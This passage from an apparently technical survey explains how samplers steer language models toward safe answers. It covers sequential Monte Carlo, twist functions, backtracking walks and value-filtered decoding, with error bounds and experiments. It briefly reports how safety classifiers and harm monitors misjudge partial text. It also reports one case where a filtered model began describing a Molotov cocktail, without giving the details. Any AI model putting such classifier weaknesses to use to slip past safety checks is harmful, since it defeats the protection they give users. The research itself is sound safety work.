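Overestimation is also a particular risk where success is rare. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) trained a small model on mathematics with a judge they had calibrated on 1,024 labelled answers. Across 25,600 answers that the small model generated during training, the judge's calibration error was 0.074, about half that of a judge that took its scores from the same underlying model's next-token probabilities. But on problems that the small model mostly failed before training, the judge's average score was 0.28, while the actual success rate was 0.17. The judge scored complete answers, so uncertainty about how a partial answer will end cannot explain the error. For safety, the corresponding cases are prompts that the base model rarely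 answers harmlessly, where accurate guidance matters most.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from mathematics, where a program can check the final answer. Measurements of safety classifiers mainly cover complete texts. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) report a calibration error of 0.138 for Qwen3Guard, a model that labels prompts and answers as safe or unsafe, and 0.088 for their own classifier. They also showed several such classifiers a prompt about credit card details one word at a time. The conventional ones became very confident as soon as the suspicious phrase appeared, and moving the phrase could reverse the verdict. A twist function that reacted the same way could strongly penalise a harmless sentence halfway through.

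StreamGuard, from *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026), is closer to an h-function for safety. It estimates how harmful the likely continuations of a partial answer are, so with a yes-or-no judge its ideal output is one minus the chance of a harmless ending. On a benchmark of 813 unsafe answers, the largest version of StreamGuard missed 4.9%, compared with 7.9% for a classifier trained to find the point where an answer has already become unsafe. The same version wrongly flagged 4.5% of the harmless answers in a separate test. These results suggest that networks can predict harm from partial answers well enough for an alarm. But an alarm only requires a score on the right side of a threshold, while conditioning also depends on whether one token is twice or ten times as safe as another.

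### Where the errors come from

Some of the error comes from noisy training labels. Li and colleagues estimated each label from only 16 completions per partial solution. StreamGuard's labels also use 16 completions, so when a partial answer turns harmful 1% of the time, there is an 85% chance that all 16 completions are harmless and the answer looks perfectly safe.

The completions may also come from the wrong model. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, split the error of a process reward model into two parts. If h′ is the chance of success when the model that produced the training completions finishes the answer, and h is the chance for the model actually in use, then

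ψ − h = (ψ − h′) + (h′ − h).

More data and better training can reduce the first bracket but leave the second unchanged, and the second is positive when the training completions come from a stronger model. Qiao and colleagues measured the two parts separately on visual mathematics problems. When the labels and the test used the same kind of completions, errors on familiar problems varied but were centred on zero, and errors on an unfamiliar set were much larger. When a weaker model wrote the test completions, the scores were too high on average even on familiar problems, and more so on unfamiliar ones.

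The same thing can happen in safety training. Suppose a developer estimates the values in the four-answer example using completions from a safety-trained model, which finishes safely 90% of the time after "Sure" and 99% of the time after "Sorry". The sampler then opens with "Sure" with probability 0.72/(0.72 + 0.198) ≈ 0.78, barely less than the base model's 0.80. Kavumba and colleagues use completions from four different models so that StreamGuard can monitor any model. They caution against generators that refuse too readily, because these hide risk. Their approach is reasonable for a general monitor, but the result is not the h-function of any one base model.

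Even when the completions come from the right model, the training examples may start from the wrong partial answers. A network trained on the base model's text learns mostly about what that model usually writes, but a steered sampler soon produces text that the base model rarely would. Rohatgi and colleagues give an extreme example with 40 random bits. The potential is zero unless the first 20 bits are all zeros, which happens about once in a million times under the base model. When they are, the potential strongly favours one secret sequence for the other 20 bits, and this sequence receives half of the posterior's probability. A network can value the first 20 bits correctly but contain no information about the secret, and its average relative error on the base model's text is still only about one in a million. A sampler that relies on this network alone can find the secret only by chance.

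Measuring the error on the posterior's text as well may not solve the problem, because an average can hide rare, enormous errors. Rohatgi and colleagues prove this with a case in which about half of the posterior's probability is on answers that start with a zero and then mostly follow a secret path of bits. The estimate is right on that path but gives every departure from it the same high value. The posterior seldom leaves the path, and the base model seldom starts with a zero, so the mean squared error of the soft value is tiny under both distributions. A sampler that uses only the estimate and the base model cannot distinguish the path from the departures. For answers of 40 bits, at least a quarter of the posterior's probability can be on answers that the sampler produces more than 100 billion times too rarely.

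## Twisted sequential Monte Carlo

A sampler that follows an inaccurate twist function produces answers in the wrong proportions, but the error on any finished answer is easy to compute. The developer knows how likely the sampler was to write the answer, how likely the base model was to write it, and whether it has the property. Importance sampling uses this information to correct the proportions once the answers are finished. Sequential Monte Carlo makes the same correction in steps while the answers are being written.

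### Importance weights

Draw K complete answers from a proposal q, which can be any distribution that gives some probability to every answer σ contains. Give each answer the weight

w(s) = p0(s) · φ(s) / q(s),

and pick one of the K with probability proportional to its weight. As K grows, the distribution of the picked answer approaches σ. The weights also estimate the normalising constant, since their average under q is

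Σ q(s) · p0(s) · φ(s) / q(s) = Σ p0(s) · φ(s) = Z.

If q equaled σ, every weight would be exactly Z. The further q is from σ, the more the weights vary, until a few answers have nearly all the weight. A common diagnostic is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², which equals K when all the weights are equal and 1 when a single answer has all the weight.

Long answers make this much worse, because the corrections multiply. In the example with three letters, a twist that was 10% too high after every a made the sampler write an a with probability 0.524 instead of 0.5. To correct for this, the sampler multiplies the weight by 0.955 for each a and by 1.05 for each b. For large K, the effective sample size is about 80% of K at 100 letters and 10% at 1,000. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2018 result by Chatterjee and Diaconis that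 the number of samples needed grows exponentially with D_KL(σ ‖ q). At 10,000 letters this divergence is 11.4 nats, which corresponds to about 85,000 samples.

With the base model as proposal and a yes-or-no property, the same rule gives 1/Z samples, as many as rejection sampling needs on average.

### Extend, weight, resample

Sequential Monte Carlo writes K answers side by side and moves computation from the unpromising ones to the promising ones. The literature calls the partial answers particles. With ψ_0 set to 1, each round has three steps:

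1. Extend every particle by one token, drawn from the proposal q(s_t | s_1:t−1).
2. Give every particle the weight w_t = [p0(s_t | s_1:t−1) / q(s_t | s_1:t−1)] · [ψ_t(s_1:t) / ψ_t−1(s_1:t−1)].
3. Draw K new particles from the current ones, with replacement and with probabilities proportional to the weights.

At the last token, the algorithm uses the true potential φ instead of ψ_T in the weight, then samples one finished answer with probability proportional to its final weight.

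The first ratio in the weight corrects for the proposal, as in importance sampling. The second increases the weight of a particle whose prospects, as estimated by the twists, have improved. Multiplying the weights over a whole answer cancels the intermediate twists and leaves p0 · φ/q, the ordinary importance weight. The twists therefore affect which partial answers the algorithm copies and drops, but not the target distribution.

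Take the four-answer example, with the base model as proposal and a network that wrongly gives "Sure" the value 0.5 instead of 0.25. The value of "Sorry" is correct at 0.95. Suppose four particles happen to draw these openings:

| Particle | Opening | Weight | Share of total | Copies drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Sure" | 0.50 | 20% | 1 |
| 2 | "Sure" | 0.50 | 20% | 0 |
| 3 | "Sure" | 0.50 | 20% | 1 |
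| 4 | "Sorry" | 0.95 | 39% | 2 |

Two particles now start with "Sure" and two with "Sorry". The base model writes the endings, and the weights become φ/ψ_1:

| Particle | Finished answer | Weight | Chance of being returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Sure", harmful | 0/0.50 = 0 | 0 |
| 2 | "Sure", safe | 1/0.50 = 2 | 49% |
| 3 | "Sorry", safe | 1/0.95 ≈ 1.05 | 26% |
| 4 | "Sorry", safe | 1/0.95 ≈ 1.05 | 26% |

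The algorithm returns a "Sure" answer 49% of the time here, close to the posterior's 51%. That is partly luck, since another draw might have produced two harmful endings. But the second round systematically corrects for the faulty twist. The network's error kept too many "Sure" particles in the first round, and their average weight in the second is only 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, compared with 1 for "Sorry" particles.

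Resampling also reduces the diversity of the particles, because copies share all their text up to that point. If the algorithm resamples 32 equally weighted particles after every token, they will typically all descend from a single particle after roughly 60 tokens. Many implementations therefore resample only when needed and multiply the weights together in between. Chan and colleagues resample when the effective sample size falls below 90% of the number of particles. Hwang and colleagues choose the steps by cross-validation.

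### Two proposals

With the base model as the proposal, the weight is ψ_t/ψ_{t−1}. This version only requires sampling from the model, so it suits Hwang and colleagues, who steer proprietary models through an interface that hides the token probabilities. Its weakness is that a good token has to be sampled by chance. If the only safe next token has probability 0.001, all 32 particles will miss it 97% of the time, and resampling can't recover it because resampling only copies existing particles.

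The twist-induced proposal uses the twist to choose the token as well:

q(s_t | s_1:t−1) = p0(s_t | s_1:t−1) · ψ_t(s_1:t) / N(s_1:t−1),

where N is the sum of p0 · ψ_t over the whole vocabulary. Then p0/q = N/ψ_t, and substituting this into the weight gives

w_t = [N/ψ_t] · [ψ_t/ψ_t−1] = N(s_1:t−1) / ψ_t−1(s_1:t−1).

For a given partial answer, the weight is the same whichever token is chosen next, so no other proposal can have a lower variance in that step. The weight is the average twist one token later divided by the current twist. This ratio is 1 whenever the twist is consistent, so no correction is needed until the last token, where the weight has the extra factor φ/ψ_T.

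Since the weight doesn't depend on the new token, one can also resample before drawing it. In the three-letter example, the probability of an a with K particles is about 0.5 + 0.024/K. At 1,000 letters, the total variation distance from the posterior is 0.55 with one particle and 0.06 with ten. Resampling removes most of each error one token after it arises, whereas in importance sampling the small errors multiply over the whole answer.

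A fine-tuned model can also serve as the proposal. Kim and colleagues do this with diffusion models and multiply the weight by the ratio of the base model's probability to the fine-tuned model's.

### An unbiased estimate and a biased answer

The algorithm estimates Z by multiplying together the average weight from each round. In the worked example the estimate is 0.61 × 1.03 ≈ 0.63, far from the true 0.39, but its expected value is exactly 0.39, even with the faulty twist. Each particle's first weight is ψ_1, and its expected weight in the second round is h_1/ψ_1. When these are multiplied, ψ_1 cancels and leaves h_1, and the average of h_1 over the base model's openings is Z.

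Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, prove the general case, for any positive twists, in a few lines. After each round, take the estimate of Z so far and multiply it by the particles' weighted average of h_t/ψ_t. This product starts at Z, and its expected next value always equals its current value because of the averaging property of h. At the end, φ has replaced ψ_T, so every ratio is 1 and the product is the finished estimate.

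The returned answer has no such guarantee. If Ẑ is a run's estimate, the same argument shows that

E[ Ẑ · 1(the run returns s) ] = Z · σ(s).

Answers therefore follow the target distribution exactly if each run is weighted by its Ẑ. A user who receives one answer from one run weights all runs equally, which biases the distribution of answers. Golowich and colleagues bound its total variation distance from the target by E|Ẑ − Z|/(2Z), so the bias is small if Ẑ hardly varies between runs.

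This bias exists even when the twists are perfect. In their example, the base model tosses fair coins and the potential doubles with every one, so under the posterior each bit is a one with probability 2/3. The algorithm uses exact twists and the base model as proposal. The bits it returns are independent, but the probability of a one is slightly too low:

| Particles | Probability of a one | Total variation distance, 100 bits | 1,000 bits |
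|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.627 | 0.32 | 0.81 |
| 32 | 0.662 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| 128 | 0.666 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

This happens because the particles compete with each other. Drawing a one gives a particle little advantage when most of the others have also drawn a one. To keep the distance constant, the number of particles has to grow with the square root of the length. The twist-induced proposal would need only one particle here because the twists are exact.

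Bad twists do more damage. Suppose the network gives "Sorry" the value 0.001 instead of 0.95 but gives "Sure" the correct value. Ten particles draw their openings from the base model, eight "Sure" and two "Sorry". The two "Sorry" particles together have 0.1% of the total weight, so resampling discards both in 99% of runs, and the algorithm can then only return an answer that starts with "Sure". In the other 1%, a "Sorry" particle survives with a final weight of 1/0.001 = 1,000, and the estimate of Z jumps to about 20. The average over all runs is still 0.39. A developer who tried the sampler a few times would see estimates scattered around 0.2, and nothing would indicate that half of the posterior was missing.

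### The experiments of 2024

According to Zhao and colleagues, Lew and colleagues applied sequential Monte Carlo to language models in 2023, but used information from only the next few tokens. In their 2024 paper, Zhao and colleagues learned the twists from a potential that scores finished answers, and tested them on models that were small by the standards of the time.

The hardest test was to find extremely toxic story openings. Plain importance sampling with the base model as proposal generally found none. Adding resampling with learned twists brought the samples very close to the posterior, but required far more particles than the twist-induced proposal did. Zhao and colleagues judged closeness by upper and lower bounds on log Z. Resampling made no visible difference with the twist-induced proposal, presumably because the twists were accurate enough to keep the weights nearly equal.

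For Zhao and colleagues' three tasks with graded potentials, the exponential rule turns the forward KL divergences into a rough number of samples that importance sampling would need to close the gap to the posterior:

| Task and model | Tokens written | Forward KL with contrastive twists (nats) | Samples needed, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-star reviews, GPT-2 Medium | 10 | 0.47 | 2 |
| Toxic stories, TinyStories | 20 | 1.07 | 3 |
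| Infilling, TinyStories | 15 | 8.87 | 7,000 |

For infilling, SIXO's twists would reduce the number to about 1,700. This is a rough estimate because the divergence is averaged over 2,000 different endings. Still, the difference between the tasks is striking given their similar lengths. Many different words can make a text toxic, whereas the infilled text has to lead into ten particular tokens. Harmlessness is probably more like toxicity, but 20 tokens is very short for an answer.

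### How many particles are enough?

Sequential Monte Carlo is known to converge as the number of particles K grows, but a developer can't tell from this whether 32 particles are enough. Golowich and colleagues identify two quantities that control the error when the base model is the proposal.

The first is C, the largest factor by which the posterior raises the probability of any next token. By the next-token rule, C is also the largest factor by which h grows from one token to the next. If staying safe requires a token to which the base model assigns probability 0.001, C is about 1,000.

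The second is how far the distribution implied by the twist, π_t ∝ p0 · ψ_t, is from the posterior's distribution over the first t tokens. They measure this by the chi-square divergence, Σ σ²/π_t − 1, which is large when the twist makes good partial answers much too rare. If it is at most D at every length, one returned answer has a total variation distance from σ of at most

T · √( C · (D + 1) / K ).

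For 100 tokens, C = 2 and perfect twists, guaranteeing a distance of 0.1 would take two million particles. The coin example satisfies these conditions and reaches a distance of 0.04 with only 32 particles, so the formula is more useful for showing which factors affect the distance than for choosing K.

A few enormous errors can make the chi-square divergence infinite. Golowich and colleagues therefore prove a version of their result that sets a threshold M and counts a partial answer as lost if its probability under π_t is more than M times too low. Lost answers add to the error in proportion to their probability under the posterior, and using more particles does not remove this error unless M also rises. A twist that fails badly on 1% of the posterior at one position therefore adds only about one percentage point to the error.

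They also propose two repairs. The first accepts a run with probability proportional to its Ẑ and otherwise starts again, which removes most of the bias from counting all runs equally. If the twists are always within a constant factor of h, the number of particles needed then grows only logarithmically with the accuracy required. The second decides whether to keep each particle without comparing it with the others. It picks an existing particle at random, extends it by a base-model token, and keeps the result with probability ψ_t/(η · ψ_t−1), where η is at least the largest factor by which the twist can grow in one token. It repeats this until it has K particles. With perfect twists, this method is exact even for K = 1, though each token takes about η tries.

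Golowich and colleagues show that no fixed number of particles works at every answer length for algorithms that choose their particles at step t without looking at twist values from later steps. Even if C is 2 and the twists are within a factor of about 20 of the truth, some cases require more than log T/(4 · log log T) particles for sufficiently long answers. With fewer, the total variation distance stays above 1/3. The formula gives only 1.3 particles for a million tokens, so this is not a practical obstacle.

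*On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* counts particles in terms of the Bellman error instead. Suppose the twist and its average one token later never differ by more than a factor of 1 + ε, and neighbouring twist values by more than a factor of L. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* proves that, with the base model as proposal,

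K = L⁶ · T · (1 + ε)^(6(T−1)) / (2δ)

particles guarantee a total variation distance of at most δ. For 100 tokens, L = 2 and δ = 0.1, this is about 58,000 particles at ε = 0.001, 12 million at ε = 0.01 and 10^29 at ε = 0.1. The number stays manageable only if ε shrinks in proportion to 1/T. Some exponential growth is unavoidable in the worst case, because the paper also proves that any algorithm limited to sampling from the base model and querying the twist needs time of order (1 + ε)^(2T/3).

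The two theories measure different things, though they seem to disagree about twists with moderate errors. The chi-square divergence measures accumulated error, while the Bellman error measures only the error at each step. In the three-letter example, the Bellman error is about 5% at every token, and ten particles were nearly enough for 1,000 letters. The errors don't build up there, since the estimate always stays within 10% of h. In the exponential cases, many small errors push the estimate in the same direction.

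The proposal matters as much as the twist. The same paper shows that a single particle drawn with the twist-induced proposal has a total variation distance of at most 2Tε from the target. For 100 tokens and ε = 0.001, this bound is 0.2. With the base model as the proposal, the same guarantee takes about 29,000 particles. However, the twist limits how close a single particle can get to the target, and adding particles can get closer.

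### Sampling error and correct answers

Golowich and colleagues tested their criteria in a setting where they could compute the exact h-function. The base model was Qwen3-0.6B with one prompt, such as "write a scene about a dragon negotiating peace with a kingdom". The target was the same model with another prompt, such as one asking for the scene as a news article. The ratio of the two probabilities for a partial answer is then a perfect twist, which they could distort by a controlled amount. They used 32 particles and answers of 32 or 64 tokens, and substituted KL divergences for quantities that were too noisy to estimate. Across 50 variants, both criteria predicted the sampling error well.

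The result was different in mathematics, where the property was a correct answer and the twist came from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the process reward model whose scores Park and colleagues found to be too high. With 32 particles, sequential Monte Carlo did at least as well as choosing the best of 32 independent solutions on the vast majority of MATH500 problems. The researchers then made the scores more or less extreme on ten of the problems. More extreme scores often increased both the chi-square divergence and the accuracy.

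They suspect that extreme scores are better at weeding out wrong partial solutions but also discard some correct ones. That loss is harmless when any correct solution will do, but it matters for a model that should keep the base model's variety of harmless answers. A developer who tunes a twist only by the share of safe answers may make it too extreme, and that measure would not show the lost variety. The divergences in these experiments were far larger than the number of particles, so the theory does not yet explain why the method worked as well as it did.

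### The cost of more particles

K particles take about K times the computation of a single answer. They can run in parallel, so with enough memory the user doesn't have to wait K times as long. A transformer stores intermediate results for every token it has processed, and each particle needs its own set. In Llama 3.1 8B at 16-bit precision, these results take up 128 kibibytes per token, or about 0.26 gigabytes for an answer of 2,000 tokens. 32 particles would need more than 8 gigabytes, about half the size of the model, although particles that begin with the same tokens can share the results for those tokens.

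A small twist network adds little running time, but estimating the twist from fresh completions at every step is much slower. Kim and colleagues found that using more completions per step improved the reward in protein design but increased the running time proportionally.

How much extra particles help depends on the measure. In Golowich and colleagues' prompt experiments, the sampling error was still falling at 128 particles, the most they tried. Chan and colleagues usually needed only ten to improve on single models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. They combined two models, or two prompts for one model, by multiplying the probabilities that each gives to a complete answer. They used the same product, computed on the partial answer, as the twist. On tasks such as word sorting, accuracy was mostly higher when the samples approximated the combined distribution more closely. This was not the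 case when they averaged the two probabilities instead, because sampling exactly from the average is only as accurate as the two models or prompts are on average.

Hwang and colleagues' agents overtook models trained with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, as the number of parallel attempts grew. But the researchers kept the best attempt instead of sampling one in proportion to its weight, so some of the gain comes from selection rather than from sampling the posterior.

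The classifier's quality limits how much safety extra particles can add. Suppose the classifier accepts every safe answer in the four-answer example and 5% of the harmful ones. The exact posterior then puts about 7% of its probability on harmful answers, and adding particles only brings the sampler closer to that figure.

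## Backtracking and filtering with imperfect estimates

Sequential Monte Carlo can drop a bad partial answer, but only if another particle holds a better one. A sampler that writes a single answer needs another way to handle a faulty estimate. One method lets the sampler delete tokens as well as add them. Another uses the estimate only to remove the most dangerous tokens and otherwise samples from the base model as usual.

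### A walk that can delete tokens

Botta and colleagues tried a simple sampler that deletes the last few tokens when a trained verifier rejects the text so far, rewrites them with the base model's most likely choices, and continues. The developer has to set the number of deleted tokens and the maximum number of rewrites by hand. Always taking the most likely token also moves the distribution of answers away from the posterior.

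VGB, the method that Rohatgi and colleagues propose, derives the chance of deletion from the estimate itself. From a partial answer s_1:t, it gives every possible move a weight:

- adding a token s_t+1 has weight p0(s_t+1 | s_1:t) · ψ_t+1(s_1:t+1)
- deleting the last token has weight ψ_t(s_1:t)

The sampler then picks a move with probability proportional to these weights. It can't delete a token from an empty answer or add one to a complete answer. In the version the theorems cover, it also stays where it is half the time, which stops it from alternating forever between odd and even lengths.

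If the estimates are exact, the weights for adding a token sum to h_t by the averaging property, so adding and deleting are equally likely. If the current estimate is too high compared with the estimates one token later, deleting becomes more likely than adding.

The table shows the four-answer example with the value of "Sure" set to 0.5 instead of the correct 0.25, and with an exact check of finished answers. It leaves out the idle steps.

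| Current text | Next move | Long-run share of time |
|---|---|---|
| empty | add "Sure" 68%, add "Sorry" 32% | 30% |
| "Sure" | delete 67%, add the safe ending 33% | 31% |
| "Sorry" | delete 50%, add the safe ending 50% | 19% |
| "Sure", safe | delete 100% | 10.2% |
| "Sorry", safe | delete 100% | 9.7% |

A typical walk starts with "Sure". Deletion has weight 0.5 and the safe ending 0.25, so the sampler probably deletes "Sure" and starts again. It might then draw "Sorry" and add the safe ending. Over a long walk, "Sure" accounts for 51% of the time spent on complete answers, exactly as under the posterior.

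Multiplying the weights at s_1:t by p0(s_1:t) shows why this works in general. Adding a token and deleting it again then both have weight p0(s_1:t+1) · ψ_t+1(s_1:t+1), so each link between a partial answer and its extension has the same weight in both directions. The long-run share of time such a walk spends at each point (its stationary distribution) is proportional to the total weight of that point's links. A complete answer has only one link, with weight p0 · ψ_T. When the final check is exact, this weight is p0 · φ, which is proportional to σ. Errors in the earlier estimates change how long the walk spends on partial answers but not the proportions among complete ones.

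The idea comes from theoretical computer science. In 1989, Alistair Sinclair and Mark Jerrum used this kind of walk to sample solutions to constraint problems, guided by rough counts of the solutions remaining at each point.

### What the theorems guarantee

The stationary distribution describes an endless walk, so a developer also needs to know how long to wait. Suppose every intermediate estimate is within a factor 1 + ε of h_t and the final check is exact. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that roughly

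T² · (1 + ε)⁴ · log(1/δ)

steps are enough, leaving out constants and smaller logarithmic factors. The walk is then at a complete answer with probability at least 1/(8(1 + ε)T), and if it is, the answer's distribution has a total variation distance of at most δ from σ. If it isn't, one runs the walk again, which brings the cost of a finished answer to around T³ steps. Making the walk linger at complete answers lowers this to around T².

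The permitted error ε does not have to shrink as answers get longer. The perturbation and delay examples, where token-by-token sampling failed, both satisfy the theorem's condition, so VGB can get as close to the posterior as the developer likes. A larger error makes the walk slower rather than less accurate. Estimates off by a factor of two multiply the bound by 16.

The T² arises because, with exact estimates, the length of the text goes up or down by one with equal probability, and such a walk takes T² moves on average to first reach length T. An answer of 1,000 tokens therefore takes a million moves on average. This is still far better than rejection sampling when valid answers are very rare. In the three-letter example, rejection sampling takes about 4 × 10^17 tries for a text of 100 letters.

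The theorem does not cover a network that gives a positive value to a partial answer with no safe ending, since no finite factor relates that value to zero. Real networks do this all the time. A second theorem requires only that the errors are small on average under the posterior:

E_σ[ψ_t/h_t] ≤ 1 + ε and E_σ[h_t/ψ_t] ≤ 1 + ε at every length t.

VGB does not need an exact final check either, but its guarantee is much weaker. It can make answers up to 48T(1 + ε)²/δ times too rare, and a set of answers holding at most a share δ of the posterior's probability can be rarer still. For 100 tokens, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, that factor is about 58,000. The guarantee is one of coverage, meaning that a developer who draws enough answers and can recognise good ones will find some, but their proportions may be far off. The number of steps grows as T⁵/δ⁴, which is 10^14 for these values before constants,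 so the result is mainly of theoretical interest. It matters because the factor grows only in proportion to T, whereas for token-by-token sampling it can grow exponentially.

Rohatgi and colleagues show that three conditions closer to what ordinary training delivers are not enough. Their secret-sequence examples rule out two of them, a small average relative error on the base model's text and a small mean squared error of the soft value. A small absolute error, |ψ_t − h_t|, also fails. Suppose the base model tosses 40 fair coins and only one secret sequence is valid. If the estimate is zero for the first 20 bits, its error there is never more than one in a million, but the sampler has to guess those 20 bits without guidance.

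A bound on absolute error is enough if it is small compared with Z. When every estimate is within ε · Z of the truth, adding ε · Z to all of them satisfies the average condition with 2ε in place of ε. For a prompt with Z = 0.001 and ε = 1, the network's error would have to stay below 0.001 on every partial answer, and the developer would have to know Z to add the right amount. The requirement is strictest on the prompts where the base model is most harmful, because Z is smallest there.

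### Experiments with VGB

In their experiments, Rohatgi and colleagues stop the walk at the first complete answer, which saves time but, as they acknowledge, makes the method inexact. In the four-answer example with the faulty value, the first complete answer starts with "Sure" 58% of the time, compared with 68% without deletion and 51% under the posterior.

The most detailed results come from the bracket task, where the language model had to complete an opening unlike most of its training text. The table summarizes 3,000 answers per method for one opening, without an exact final check. A step is one move of the walk or, for the best-of-8 method, one candidate token.

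| Method | Steps per answer | Valid answers | Distinct valid answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 17 | 2.8% | 43 |
| Token-by-token guidance | 17 | 58% | 132 |
| Highest-valued of 8 candidates for each token | 136 | 97.5% | 18 |
| VGB | 393 | 93.2% | 137 |
| VGB with momentum | 78 | 96.4% | 120 |

VGB was nearly as accurate as picking the highest-valued candidate, and found more than seven times as many different answers. It took 23 times as many steps as token-by-token guidance, somewhat more than the 17² = 289 moves expected with exact estimates. Momentum, which makes the walk more likely to continue adding or continue deleting, cut the number of steps to a fifth. However, in a separate test of the proportions among valid answers, the momentum version did no better than token-by-token guidance.

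That test used 12 openings and an exact final check. VGB's average error in the positions of opening brackets was 0.25, compared with 0.39 for token-by-token guidance. It took 416 steps on average, while plain rejection sampling took 604. Rejection sampling is exact and easy to run in parallel, so VGB's advantage was small here. The base model completed these openings correctly 1% to 10% of the time, and the case for VGB gets stronger as that rate falls.

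On strings of up to ten letters made from a, b and c, VGB had a lower KL divergence from the posterior than token-by-token guidance, and the difference grew with length. The number of steps grew roughly with the square of the length when the network had plenty of training data, and considerably faster when it had little. In the parity task, where networks detected a mistake one token too late, VGB found valid answers in less wall-clock time once the networks had some training. Its lead grew with the number of blocks, because it could delete a wrong block instead of failing at the end.

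The only trained estimate for an ordinary pretrained model was for a coding task, in which Qwen2.5-0.5B wrote a test case for a Python function that appends an item to a list. With an exact final check, VGB reduced the error in the distribution of list lengths from 92 to 70, but did not clearly improve the mix of data types or the number of distinct tests. VGB was more accurate than token-by-token guidance when the value network used an average over all the tokens written so far, but not when the network used only the latest token's internal representation.

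VGB can also improve constrained decoding without a trained network. Rohatgi and colleagues asked the same model for a 32-token story without the letter "e", and it succeeded in 6 of 10,000 unguided attempts. Blocking every token with an "e" produced text such as "hamburgars". For VGB, they assumed that each token still to be generated had the same fixed chance of avoiding the letter, and tried values from 0.1 to 0.5. A language model used to compare the stories rated VGB's more coherent across a broad range of these values.

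### Filtering out dangerous tokens

Deleting and rewriting text is slow, and it makes sense only if a developer wants the posterior's proportions. Many developers would settle for a model that behaves as before except when an answer is heading for trouble. Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, pursue this aim with a threshold c:

q(s_t | s_1:t−1) = p0(s_t | s_1:t−1) · 1[h_t(s_1:t) ≥ c] / R_t,

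where R_t is the base model's total probability on the tokens that pass. The rule removes every token after which the chance of a safe ending is below c, and keeps the proportions among the others. At each step, this is the closest distribution to the base model's, in KL divergence, that uses only tokens above the threshold.

The result for the whole answer usually differs from the posterior. In the four-answer example, no threshold gives "Sure" its posterior probability of 51%. A threshold below 0.25 leaves it at its original 80%, and a threshold between 0.25 and 0.95 removes it.

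With exact values, the filter cannot lower expected safety. The proof works backwards from the end of the answer. Before each token, the current value is the average of the values one token later. Removing the values below c can only raise that average, provided some values remain. So if filtering all the later tokens does not lower safety, filtering this one does not either. For a yes-or-no property, exact values even guarantee that every finished answer is safe, because a harmful answer has value 0 and falls below any positive threshold. The filter can reject every token only at the start, since a text with a value of at least c always has some continuation with a value of at least c.

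A learned estimate provides neither guarantee. In one of Einbinder and colleagues' examples, a user asks about Molotov cocktails. The base model declines and suggests safe alternatives, while the filtered model starts to describe how to make one.

### How often the filter changes a safe answer

The sampler draws a token from the base model and keeps it if its value is at least c. Otherwise it draws again, up to 40 candidates in the main experiments, and takes the highest-valued one if they all fail. An answer whose values never fall below c is therefore exactly what the base model would have written. The sampler intervenes needlessly when the value falls below c although the base model would have finished safely.

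For one prompt, Einbinder and colleagues prove that the share of safe answers with such a dip is at most

[c/(1 − c)] · [(1 − Z)/Z].

The proof uses the odds of harm, (1 − h_t)/h_t. Among answers that end safely, these odds are a martingale that starts at (1 − Z)/Z. By Ville's inequality, a non-negative martingale reaches k times its starting value with probability at most 1/k. If h_t falls below c, the odds have risen above (1 − c)/c. Setting k times the starting value equal to (1 − c)/c and solving for 1/k gives the bound.

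In the four-answer example with c = 0.3, the bound is 67%. The actual share is 51%, because the filter disrupts exactly the safe answers that start with "Sure". At the same threshold, the bound is 4.8% for a prompt that the base model answers safely 90% of the time. When Z is 0.1, the formula gives more than 100%, so the bound is uninformative for prompts that the base model answers harmfully this often.

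The proof requires exact values, so in practice the researchers choose c on held-out safe answers, using conformal calibration to keep needless interventions below a target rate α. This also makes the filter tolerant of poor calibration, because a threshold depends mostly on the ranking of answers. Their network had a calibration error between 0.13 and 0.20 but separated safe from unsafe answers well.

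### Sensitivity to errors in the values

Einbinder and colleagues compare the filter with tilting by expected safety at strength λ. If every estimated value is within η of the truth, estimation errors shift the tilted distribution at one step by at most tanh(λη/2) in total variation distance. They change the filtered distribution only if they move some token's value across the threshold c, and the largest possible shift depends on how much probability the base model gives to tokens with values within η of c.

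Small errors therefore either leave the filter's output unchanged or change it greatly, depending on whether an opening's value is near the threshold. In the four-answer example with η = 0.1 and c = 0.5, no value is near the threshold, so the errors change nothing. With c = 0.3, estimating the value of "Sure" as 0.31 instead of 0.25 raises its probability from 0 to 80%. Under tilting with λ = 2, errors of up to 0.1 change the probability of "Sure" by at most ten percentage points.

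Another theorem gives conditions under which the filter achieves higher expected safety than tilting when errors push all values towards the threshold. The comparison somewhat favours the filter, because every token it keeps must have an estimated value of at least c, while for tilting only the average must equal c. The filter is therefore stricter even without errors, which partly explains its higher expected safety.

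### Tests on chat models

Einbinder and colleagues tested the filter with Mistral-7B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma 4 E4B, on prompts from three safety datasets (HH-RLHF, BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF). The base model p0 was therefore a model that had already had safety training, rather than a raw pretrained one. The value network took the model's internal representations as input and was trained on 5,000 prompts with 16 or 24 answers each. Another copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct labelled the answers as safe or unsafe.

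The baselines used the same value network. Controlled Decoding tilts by expected safety, CARDS approximates a similar tilt by rejection sampling, and ARGS adds a multiple of the value to each token's probability and picks the token with the highest total. At comparable safety, the filter's answers were the most similar to the base model's. Its trade-off between safety and helpfulness was at least as good as the baselines' on HH-RLHF and BeaverTails, but no better on PKU-SafeRLHF.

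The results on HH-RLHF show what the target rate α does. The base model's answers were harmless 84% of the time.

| Target α | Answers left unchanged | Harmless | Helpful | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83% | 83.0% | 50.0% | 69 |
| 0.25 | 64% | 89.5% | 47.5% | 65 |
| 0.45 | 44% | 93.5% | 45.0% | 62 |
| 0.65 | 31% | 96.0% | 43.0% | 57 |
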